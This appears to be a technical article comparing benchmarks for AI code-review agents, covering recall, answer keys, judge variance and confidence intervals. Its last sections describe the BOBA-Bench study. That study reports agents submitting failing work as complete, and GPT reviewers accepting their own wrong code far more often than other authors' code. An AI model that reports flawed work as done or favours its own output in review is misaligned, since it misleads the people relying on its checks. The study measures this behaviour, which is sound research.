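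All ten models did worse on the after-merge bugs, as expected, since at least one human reviewer had already missed them. For a team that wants an agent to catch what its people miss, 64.2% is therefore the more relevant figure. Scores are lower on other collections of known defects, and in *CR-Bench-v2* the strongest agent found only about a third of the defects.

The table gives results for four of the models, averaged over the two kinds of task.

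| Model | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 48.2% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.8% | 55.3% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 53.8% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 63.3% | 71.9% | 77.3% | 6.3 | $2.97 |

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 24 percentage points in recall@5 but by 6 points in recall@1. A developer who reads only the top finding would therefore see a modest improvement. Of the other 18 points, about 10 come from findings ranked second or third and 8 from findings ranked fourth or fifth. Opus 4.6 lists 2.3 findings on average, so it seldom lists a fourth or fifth.

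So up to three quarters of the gain depends on the longer list. That part of the gain is still real, because an extra finding counts only if it describes the known bug. But the older model may also have detected some of these bugs without reporting them.

An experiment with Opus 4.8 helps separate the two explanations. The standard prompt encourages the model to report only important findings. When the researchers asked for a comprehensive list instead, the average number of findings rose from 2.8 to 4.7, and Recall@5 rose from 58.3% to 64.1%. That increase closed about two fifths of Opus 5's 13.6-point lead under the standard prompt. Better detection could explain the rest, although Opus 5's list was still longer.

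The number of findings also depends on how a model responds to instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that a prompt such as "be conservative" may lead the model to report fewer findings, and recommends asking for all of them and filtering afterwards. Two models given the same prompt may therefore apply different thresholds for reporting, and recall@5 partly measures that threshold.

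Security reviews show a similar pattern with newer models. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, recall rises from 55.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 76.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The share of tasks in which the first finding is right changes much less clearly, from 44–46% to 45–57%. (These are ranges because the judge did not always identify which finding had earned the credit.)

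### The findings that nobody scored

CRBugBench doesn't score false alarms. An Opus 5 review contains 6.3 findings on average, and at most one bug per review is in the answer key, so on average more than five findings per review go unscored. For Opus 4.6, slightly under two go unscored. Some of the unscored findings are presumably real bugs, others may be trivial or wrong, and the benchmark gives no way to tell them apart. A team that switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would catch more known bugs but have nearly three times as many findings to read.

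There is some evidence that most unscored findings are real. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents search whole repositories for bugs and compared the results with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. A panel of models judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real. Yet the researchers estimate that, at their current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade. Anthropic also says that Opus 5's additional findings are mostly real, but it is describing its own product. Neither source gives a precision figure for CRBugBench, and a correct finding may not be worth a developer's time.

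### What makes a bug hard to find

Yang and colleagues studied which bugs agents miss by fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model of how the chance of detection varies with several factors at once, whose results are odds ratios. The odds of detection are the chance that the agent finds the bug divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a bug that agents find 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.5 would halve these odds to 0.75, or a detection rate of 43%.

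The last column of the table applies each ratio to a bug that agents would otherwise find 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Difference, with other factors equal | Odds ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Diff is larger by one standard deviation (on a log scale) | 0.59 | 47% |
| Diff contains one more kind of change, such as tests or configuration | 0.80 | 54% |
| Pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 44% |
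| Bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.45 | 41% |
| Bug is severe | 1.91 | 74% |
| Bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 80% |

Whether a bug is visible in the diff makes the largest difference to whether agents find it. Agents can read files outside the diff, such as the invoicing module in the discount example, but they often fail to connect those files to the change.

The result for bug-fixing pull requests is less obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an agent concentrates on whether the fix solves the reported problem and pays less attention to what else it might break. Programming language made no significant difference, and neither did repository size once they had accounted for diff size.

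These are associations in historical data, so making a pull request smaller would not necessarily raise detection by the amount in the table. A language model assigned the visibility labels, and its agreement with human annotators was only moderate to good (kappa 0.68). A model may be more likely to label a bug "visible" if it is a kind that models easily understand, which would exaggerate the effect of visibility.

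Visibility also partly explains why agents do worse on the proprietary code. Their performance there dropped by up to 25.5%, probably meaning percentage points, since the paper reports gains that way. Only 22.8% of the proprietary bugs are visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this difference accounts for just a fifth of the drop. The company's code may also require specialised knowledge that the models lack, and the models may have seen some of the public code in training.

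It is unclear how much such familiarity helps. The vulnerability benchmark tested five models on flaws fixed before and after their training cutoffs. Four did slightly worse on the later flaws, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Training data may still affect scores on CRBugBench, where many of the public bugs are years old.

### Reading the right file and missing the bug

The agents spent 39% of their turns opening files, 36% searching, and 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often, in 9.7% of its turns. Its median review lasted 35 turns, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

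Running code helped find bugs in a few cases. In a task involving yt-dlp, a program that downloads online videos, Opus 5 fetched archived pages, ran the new code on them and found that it could extract an identifier from only two of nine livestream pages. In another task, Opus 5 installed a development kit and built a small test project to prove that a required library was missing from the finished program. Other models missed both bugs. However, these cases don't establish that running code more often would raise the overall score.

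Agents usually opened the right file even when they missed the bug. Six of the stronger models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. In more than half of the misses, therefore, the agent commented on the right file but about a different problem. The same was true of 68% of the misses in the vulnerability study. A benchmark that gave credit for naming the right file would greatly overstate how often agents find the bug.

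The researchers also read 20 tasks where the agents' results differed. Many failures occurred because the agents needed knowledge that was not in the diff, such as how the rest of the repository behaved or what an external library guaranteed. In a few others, the agents relied on misleading text or code.

In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved of it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the defective line as an example of correct code and checked other parts of the file against it.

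This kind of error is a particular concern when a model has written the change. That model usually also writes the description and the code comments, so if it has misunderstood its own code, all three may be consistent with one another. Withholding the description would remove one source of false reassurance, but the reviewer would know less about what the change should do.

### Prompts, reasoning effort and extra agents

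GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, found more bugs when it reasoned more. It found about 36% of them at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Small models can still be good value. In the main comparison, Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's recall for 21% of the cost.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers compared the comprehensive prompt with several ways of using more than one agent.

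| Configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol | Recall@5 | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| Comprehensive prompt | 62.7% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
| Second agent improves the review | 59.6% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| Three reviews merged into one | 60.8% | 3.8 | $6.31 |
| Five reviews merged into one | 62.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 59.8% | 3.4 | $6.24 |
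| One agent directs several sub-agents | 58.5% | 3.6 | $6.44 |

The comprehensive prompt did slightly better than five merged reviews at about a sixth of the cost, and it was cheaper than the standard prompt. However, it produced the longest list of findings in the table. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so the comparison leaves out the time developers spend reading the extra findings.

The comprehensive prompt barely helped Opus 5. Findings rose from 6.3 to 10 per review, but recall@5 slipped from 71.9% to 71.2%, and recall@10 rose by only 1.4 points. The model was apparently already reporting most of what it could find. Yang and colleagues conclude that instructions that help one model may be useless for its successor, and they advise teams to retest their review setup whenever they change models.

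Changing the model can also change the cost of a review. When the researchers ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it started an average of nine sub-agents per review, and the cost rose sharply. Opus 4.8 averaged 0.1 in the same tool, and Opus 5 started none in Copilot's tool. Anthropic's guide confirms that Opus 5 delegates work more readily than earlier models and recommends setting a limit.

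### What the human figure means

Yang and colleagues write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent alone catches 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. The human score had to be 50% because the researchers chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that human reviewers had missed. With 800 caught and 200 missed, it would have been 80%.

The combined figure inherits this problem. Humans caught all of the before-merge bugs by definition, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the after-merge bugs, so the total is the average of 100% and 64.2%. In general, if humans catch a share *h* of all bugs, then

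combined share = *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.642.

The next table shows how the results would change with *h* if the agent's two detection rates stayed the same.

| Share caught by humans | Agent alone | Humans and agent together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 89.3% |

In a footnote, the researchers say that their data collection found similar numbers of both kinds of bug (49.7% and 50.3%), which gives the even split some support. They add that the balance could differ in projects with stricter or looser review. The counts also depend on which discussions and bug reports the filters kept. They exclude bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true share that human reviewers catch is probably lower, although the agent's success with those bugs is also unknown.

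Measuring how well people find defects requires an experiment in which they review code with known defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a five-file Java change with two planted defects and did not tell them about the defects. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. The researchers saw no effect of file order for the other defect.

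The sampling also complicates the paper's comparison of humans and agents. Yang and colleagues report that humans are better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. But a bug counts as missed by humans only if people later reported and fixed it. People are more likely to report a crash than code that is hard to maintain, so severe bugs would be overrepresented among the human misses even if reviewers were equally good at finding both kinds of problem.

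The benchmark does establish that humans and agents miss different bugs. Opus 5 failed to report about a fifth of the bugs that humans had caught, and it found nearly two thirds of those that humans had missed. The 82.1% also depends on the assumption that people would review just as carefully if they could see an agent's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that gives reason to doubt this. Expert developers who received model-written reviews found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

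## Why code review benchmarks give the same tool different scores

Suppose a review tool makes ten comments on a change. Four report real defects and six are mistaken. The answer key lists only one defect, which one of the four comments describes. Measured precision is 10%, although true precision is 40%. A more complete key would raise the score without any change to the comments.

Measured recall can be too high or too low. If a change contains eight defects but the answer key lists only one, a tool that finds four of the eight has a true recall of 50%. Its measured recall is 100% if the listed defect is among those four and zero if it isn't. Averaging over many changes helps only if the listed defects are typical of all the defects in the code.

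Benchmarks differ in how they treat comments about defects that aren't in the answer key. CRBugBench doesn't report precision, and neither does *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of review agents, which warns that a comment missing from the key may still be valid. In *How we benchmark AI code reviewers*, Elsayed, who writes for the review vendor Tenki, counts every unmatched comment against precision. Elsayed acknowledges that some of these comments point to real problems, but says that separating them would require labelling by hand.

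Wrong labels distort verdicts in a similar way, as Farrag found with the short Python programs.

### What each kind of key gets wrong

| Answer key | Wrongly counted as a miss | Wrongly counted as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by human reviewers | Not repeating a human's question, personal preference or mistaken objection | A real defect that the humans overlooked |
| Defects confirmed later | Not reporting a bug that the researchers traced to the wrong change | A real defect that nobody has yet reported or fixed |
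| Defects planted on purpose | Not reporting a planted edit that turns out to be harmless | A real defect that was there before the planting |
| Lists extended by models | Not reporting a fault that several models imagined | A real defect that none of those models found |

Human review comments are plentiful, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe them as a noisy and incomplete answer key. Defects that developers later fixed are more clearly real, though the answer key for a given change may list only one of them.

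When researchers plant defects, they control the list used to score a reviewer. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* describes the company's own test, which has 580 planted issues in 100 real pull requests. People validated the issues, but Qodo concedes that they may not match the mistakes developers naturally make. The list also omits any defects that were there before the planting. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, and a correct report of an error already present counted as a false positive.

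Language models can help complete a benchmark's list of known bugs, but the list will then tend to leave out bugs that the models all miss. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* (2026) tests eight tools, including the company's own, on 67 bugs. According to Jai's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (2026), Entelligence built the list by having three models write review comments, keeping those that won a majority vote, and then asking its own staff to validate them. The vote would probably have removed a real bug that only one of the three models noticed.

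In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in an answer key of 136 expert-labelled issues in 50 pull requests. They found 41 concerns missing from the key that at least three independent families of tools had raised. Some of these may be mistakes the tools share. The key also included six issues that none of 20 tools had reported, so a key built only from the tools' output would have left them out.

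The same researchers tried to avoid expert lists by observing what developers do. In their larger dataset, a suggestion counts as correct if the developer then acts on it. A valid suggestion that the developer postpones therefore counts as a false alarm, and a defect that both the tool and the developer miss is not counted. For the 11 tools they scored both ways, the two precision rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The F1 rankings were unrelated (−0.05), so a tool's overall rank depended heavily on the choice of answer key.

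### Turning human comments into tests

A human comment is a better answer key if someone can check whether the code's author has dealt with it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned comments into automated tests. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. GPT-5.2 discarded questions, praise and other comments that did not raise a specific, checkable problem, leaving 595 comments.

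GPT-5.2 then tried to write a test for each comment. The test had to fail on the code the human had reviewed and pass on the version where the author had addressed the comment. As a last check, a coding agent had to fix the code using the human comment, without seeing the test. The final benchmark has 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

The researchers score each review tool by giving its comments to the same coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent revises the change, and the researchers run the hidden tests on the result.

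| Tool | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% counts every test that at least one of the four tools passed (97 of 234, or 41.5%). The best single tool passed fewer than a third of the tests. Human reviewers score 100% in the paper because the researchers kept only human comments that had led the agent to a passing fix.

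Behavioural tests run the code and check what it does. Structural tests inspect the source text, for instance for a particular type of field. Three of the tools, including Claude Code and Codex, each passed 16 of the 42 behavioural tests, even though Claude Code made about four times as many comments as Codex. The difference between those two tools' scores comes entirely from the structural tests.

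A structural test can fail a tool that found the problem. In one change to PostHog, a product analytics program, a developer stored column names in fields limited to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code pointed out the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 characters or documenting it. The test checks for the unlimited type, so the revised code failed.

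Zhang, Ruan and colleagues argue that a good review should lead to the right repair. That standard is reasonable but stricter than checking whether the reviewer noticed the defect. The score also depends on how well the coding agent carries out the advice.

Two annotators also read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The tools may therefore have written mostly sensible reviews despite their low pass rates. They commented less often than people on design, documentation and maintainability, and more often on testing and unusual inputs. Many of the concerns that people raised and the tools missed were not defects in the narrow sense.

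### Several rounds of review

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, which also takes its answer key from human comments but follows each problem through revisions of the code. It has 2,269 tasks in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 review rounds. The model receives the current diff and the earlier discussion. It must identify the defects and say whether each is new, still open, resolved or reopened.

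A language model extracted the defects from the reviewers' comments and merged entries that described the same problem in different rounds. The researchers ran this process three times and kept only the tasks on which all three runs agreed. Two developers then checked each task independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Of the seven general-purpose models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 for finding defects (0.551), with 57.9% precision and 63.0% recall. GPT-5.2 was second at 0.542, and Qwen3 Max was lowest at 0.357. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

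The answer key uses a broad definition of "defect". About 65% of its entries concern things such as naming, comments, layout, code organisation and missing tests, and only 35% concern how the program behaves. More than a fifth are trivial, such as misspellings. A model that reported every functional bug and nothing else would still have low recall.

Zheng and colleagues also excluded any pull request they could trace as the source of a later bug. This makes the answer key more complete for the remaining changes, but it removes many cases in which human reviewers missed something. The earlier discussion may also make the task easier, because it can already describe a defect that hasn't been fixed yet. An F1 of 0.55 on this benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would find bugs that nobody has mentioned.

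### One known defect per change

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used defects that developers later fixed. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of issues and fixes from open-source Python projects, and traced each bug to its source much as CRBugBench does. They dropped bugs that led back to no pull request or to several, and bugs that a model classified as impossible to catch in review. That left 584 changes with one known defect each. The published scores use a subset of 174, of which 63 come from Django.

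A language model labels each comment a "bug hit" if it identifies the known defect, a "valid suggestion" if it makes another good point, or "noise" if it is wrong or unhelpful. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2026, precision was the number of bug hits divided by the total number of comments, so every valid suggestion lowered precision, even if it reported a real defect that the benchmark didn't list.

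The same team dropped precision in *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November. The main measure is now the share of changes in which at least one comment identifies the known defect. The other is

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments.

The tool in the opening example would have a precision of 10% by the old formula and a usefulness rate of 40% by the new one, if the judge labelled all its comments correctly.

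The researchers tested four models in two set-ups. In one, the model reviewed the change in a single pass. In the other, called Reflexion, it reviewed the change and then revised its review. With Reflexion, GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the known defects and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, averaged over three judges. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 found 28.9% and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B found 7.1%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 71.9% on CRBugBench, much higher than the models in CR-Bench-v2 scored on CR-Bench. But Opus 5 is a newer model and could search the repository and run code, while the models in CR-Bench-v2 had no tools and worked from the diff and the description. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that CR-Bench's bugs are twice as hard.

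### Useful comments that miss the bug

The team also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product. It found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The two figures can differ this much because the first is a share of changes and the second is a share of comments.

The 8.1% corresponds to about 14 of the 174 changes. Suppose the tool made 200 comments, of which 14 identified known defects, 142 made other valid points and 44 were noise. Its usefulness rate would be 78% (156 of 200), but it would have missed the known defect in 160 of the 174 changes.

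The standard for a "valid suggestion" is also low. The label covers remarks about style, performance and maintainability, and the judge is told to use "noise" only for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful. The 78.0% therefore doesn't measure the share of comments that report real defects. Some valid suggestions may still describe unlisted bugs, so the tool's recall for all defects could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

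For a team that wants to stop bugs before they reach users, the detection rate is more informative than the usefulness rate, which is a better guide to whether developers will be willing to keep reading the comments.

### How the judge changes the score

The 78.0% is an average of three very different judgments of the same comments. The table shows each judge's results for Gemini Code Assist and the two systems with the highest detection rates.

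| System and measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Code Assist, useful comments | 77.7% | 98.1% | 58.1% |
| Gemini Code Assist, known defects found | 7.5% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, useful comments | 78.5% | 97.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, known defects found | 28.2% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with Reflexion, useful comments | 89.5% | 99.4% | 80.4% |
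| GPT-5.2 with Reflexion, known defects found | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% |

The judges' ratings differ much more on usefulness than on detection. A judge can check whether a comment identifies the known defect by comparing it with a written description. Rating the usefulness of any other comment requires determining whether it is correct, but the prompt does not include the diff under review, so a plausible but false comment could easily pass as a valid suggestion.

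Even the judges' smaller disagreement about detection changes which system comes first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks GPT-5.2 with Reflexion first, while the other two judges rank GPT-5-mini with Reflexion first.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the scores. When GPT-5.4 judged the single-pass reviews by GPT-5.2, it labelled 99.1% of the comments useful under the standard prompt, 94.3% under a "strict" prompt and 35.4% under a "lenient" one. The lenient prompt produced the lowest usefulness rate with DeepSeek too. The detection rate varied less, at 31.0% under the standard prompt, 24.7% under the strict one and 23.6% under the lenient one.

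Human labels are not a reliable standard either. Three experienced developers labelled 60 of the comments, and each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude matched the majority label on 71.7%. Most of its errors were bug hits it had labelled as valid suggestions, which would make the detection rates based on its labels slightly too low.

Comparisons scored by the same judge are more trustworthy than the detection rates themselves. Reflexion improved detection for all four models, whichever judge scored them, although GPT-5.2's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

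Older automatic measures, which count the words a comment shares with a human reviewer's, agree less with human decisions than model judges do. Zheng and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human decisions, using a weighted kappa to measure agreement. Two word-overlap measures reached 0.21 and 0.27, while model judges deciding whether a comment identified a listed defect reached 0.67 to 0.73. In one c-CRAB example, Codex reported the same crash as the human reviewer in different words and scored zero on one of the overlap measures.

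### How Greptile scored both 82% and 45%

Vendors publish most of the tests that compare finished products. Jai found in February 2026 that every vendor with a published benchmark had ranked first in its own. Jai writes for DeepSource, which also sells code review and has published a security benchmark. In one of Jai's examples, Greptile reported 82% for its own tool, while a rival that used the same five repositories reported 45% for the same tool.

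The first figure comes from Greptile's *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)*. The company chose ten bug fixes from each of five open-source projects, traced each bug to the change that introduced it, and opened that change as a new pull request. Five tools reviewed all 50 changes with their default settings. A bug counted as caught if a comment on a specific line flagged the faulty code and explained the impact, but not if the tool mentioned it only in the summary.

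By this standard Greptile caught 41 of the 50 bugs, or 82%. Its other comments did not affect the result, however many were wrong. The company rated its own tool's noise level as "High", based on the number of comments.

The second figure comes from *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* (Utture, 2025). Utture works for Augment Code, whose tool came first in the test. He used the same 50 pull requests but corrected the answer key and added missing issues, partly by checking the key against the tools' output. A tool's comment counted as correct if it matched an issue in the key. These issues, called "golden comments", are problems that a competent human reviewer would be expected to catch. Greptile's precision and recall were both 45%.

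The two scores therefore measure different things. Greptile caught 82% of 50 preselected bugs in one test and had 45% recall on a longer list in the other. The tests were also about five months apart, so the product may have changed.

Elsayed removes this last difference by rescoring the comments from Greptile's original run. Tenki's key has 122 bugs in the same 50 changes, and three model judges decide by majority vote whether a tool caught each one. The definition of "caught" is almost the same as Greptile's.

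| Test | Answer key | Greptile's recall | Greptile's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile, July 2025 | One known bug in each of 50 changes | 82% | Not measured |
| Augment Code, December 2025 | Longer, corrected list for the same changes | 45% | 45% |
| Tenki, May 2026, using the July 2025 comments | 122 bugs in the same changes | 36% | 16% |

The longer key explains much, but not all, of the fall from 82% to 36%. Elsayed also counts the changes in which a tool caught at least one listed bug. Greptile did so in 31 of 50, down from 41 in the original benchmark, which gave credit only for one particular bug per change. Tenki's key still includes those original bugs, so a longer list could only raise this count. The drop must come from different decisions about which comments matched.

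For the other four tools, the count changed by three or fewer. Greptile may have been generous when it marked its own comments, or the model judges may have been too strict with them. The totals don't show which, and Tenki also has an interest in the outcome, since its own tool came first. But the rescoring shows that two evaluators can apply nearly the same written rule to the same comments and disagree about at least ten cases in 50.

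Precision also differs between the two later tests. Of the 283 comments in Greptile's original run, 233 matched nothing on Tenki's key and counted as errors, though some may be correct. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, whose team includes employees of Greptile and Augment, report that each new examination of these 50 pull requests has found real issues that the previous one missed, with no sign that the list is nearly complete.

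### What 50 cases can show

Even with a perfect key and a perfect judge, 50 cases leave a wide margin of error. If a tool catches a share *p* of *n* independent bugs, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For 41 of 50, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 50), or 5.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 71% to 93%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 69% to 90%.

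This interval describes how the tool might perform on other bugs chosen and scored the same way. It does not explain the gap between 82% and 45%, because both tests used the same pull requests. Even if the 45% had come from a separate sample of 50 bugs, its interval would run from about 31% to 59%, still well below Greptile's.

The margin of error matters more when rankings are close. In Greptile's test, Cursor caught 29 bugs (58%) and GitHub Copilot caught 27 (54%). Each score has a margin of about 14 points, so the order of the two tools means very little. Results for subgroups are even less reliable. Greptile's 100% score for high-severity bugs is based on 14 bugs, and a tool with a true catch rate of 77% would catch all 14 about once in 40 tries.

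A test would need about 385 independent cases to bring the margin of error down to five points for a tool that catches half of all bugs. Bugs from the same project may be similar, so a test that uses only five projects would probably need more cases.

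## Ten models judging finished work in BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon published the benchmark BOBA-Bench in November 2026. Small samples are less of a problem here because ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong. The models gave verdicts instead of comments, and hidden tests determined which verdicts were correct, so the scores do not depend on a model judge. The best model did somewhat better than chance, and the others did hardly better than chance.

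### Where the code came from

BOBA-Bench mainly measures how well coding agents work when nobody checks them. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made, and a language model wrote its specification from the tests the developers added at the time. An agent reads the specification, changes the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits the result when it considers the request complete. The next request arrives in a new conversation, but the agent has to build on the code it submitted.

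After each submission, a grader runs the hidden tests for that request and for all earlier ones. The agent does not learn the outcome. A submission fails if it does not pass the tests for the new request or breaks a test that passed before. Since the agent had reported the work as done, a failure normally means that it overlooked a mistake.

About 8.6% of submissions failed, and agents seldom fixed the errors later. On average, the final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of chains. Unnoticed failures also made later work harder. In a comparison with three models, agents failed a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often after an unnoticed failure than when they started the same request from the developers' own code. A reviewer that caught these mistakes immediately would therefore be useful.

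### Matched pairs of wrong and correct code

For the review experiment, each of the ten models contributed 109 pairs of its own submissions. Each pair contains two attempts at the same request, a wrong one that failed the hidden tests and a correct one that passed. Because of this matching, a reviewer can't score well by rejecting all code for difficult requests or all code from a weak model.

Cuadron and Gupta removed identifying details from the version history and did not tell reviewers who had written the code. Each review took place in a fresh sandbox, where the reviewer could write and run tests, using up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time for its commands. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations, including their own, for a total of 21,800 reviews.

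In the table, a reviewer tells a pair apart if it rejects the wrong half and accepts the correct one. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.19) | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.07) | 6.5% |
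| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.07) | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.05) | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | 3.7% |

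The three GPT models were strict reviewers and the other seven were lenient. Opus 5.5, which also completed the most chains as an author, rejected 23.0% of the wrong code and accepted 92.2% of the correct code. Its J is 0.230 + 0.922 − 1 = 0.152, far below the maximum of 0.95 in the hardware study.

GPT-6 Astra caught much more of the wrong code, 59.6%, but accepted only 41.6% of the correct code. Its J is 0.596 + 0.416 − 1 = 0.012, which means it rejected wrong code and correct code at almost the same rate. It caught more mistakes than Opus 5.5 only because it rejected more code of both kinds.

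The published rates also determine what the two reviewers did with whole pairs, assuming that all their reviews ended in a decision.

| Verdicts on a pair | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the wrong half, accepts the correct half | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| Accepts both | 73.4% | 33.0% |
| Rejects both | 4.2% | 51.0% |
| Accepts the wrong half, rejects the correct half | 3.6% | 7.4% |

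Opus 5.5 gave the two halves different verdicts in fewer than a quarter of pairs, and when it did, it was right about five times in six. Astra was nearly as likely to get the halves the wrong way round as the right way round. It rejected both halves in 51% of pairs, compared with an expected 35% if the two verdicts were unrelated. Something the halves share, such as the request, apparently affected its verdict more than whether the code worked did.

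For the two GLM models and Fable 5, subtracting both error rates from 1 doesn't give J, because some of their reviews ended without a decision. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the difference is about 0.10. This is the share of undecided reviews among wrong code plus the share among correct code, so roughly one review in twenty was undecided. Even if all of those reviews had reached the right verdict, J would be only 0.08.

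### Why neither kind of reviewer works as a gate

Half of the code in the experiment was wrong, but agents in the chains got only 8.6% of submissions wrong. The next table uses the lower figure, applying the two reviewers' error rates to 1,000 submissions of which 86 are wrong and 914 are correct.

| | No reviewer | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong submissions caught | 0 | 20 | 51 |
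| Correct submissions rejected | 0 | 71 | 534 |
| Share of rejections that are right | n/a | 22% | 9% |
| Share of accepted submissions that are correct | 91.4% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

If Opus 5.5 screened the submissions, 66 of the 86 mistakes would still get through, and someone would have to handle 91 rejections, 71 of them unjustified. Astra would reject more than half of all submissions, and its rejections would be correct about as often as random ones. The code accepted by either model would be hardly more reliable than the submissions as a whole.

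Adjusting the threshold would not solve this problem. A stricter prompt might help Opus 5.5 catch more mistakes, but the model would probably also reject much more correct code, because it has so little ability to tell correct code from incorrect code.

### How reviewers treated their own code

The three GPT models were much less strict with their own code, although nobody had told them it was theirs. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other authors' wrong code. Each also rejected only 14% to 34% of its own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other authors' correct code.

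So they were more lenient when reviewing their own code, but about as good at telling correct code from wrong code. They accepted wrong code 30 to 36 points more often than when reviewing other authors' code, and rejected correct code 27 to 31 points less often. These changes nearly cancel out in J, which was between 0.09 lower and 0.01 higher.

Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other authors'. The difference was smaller for Opus 5 (94% and 88%) and GLM-5.3 (98% and 94%), and the other four showed no clear difference. However, a reviewer that accepts more than 90% of all wrong code can't accept its own at a much higher rate.

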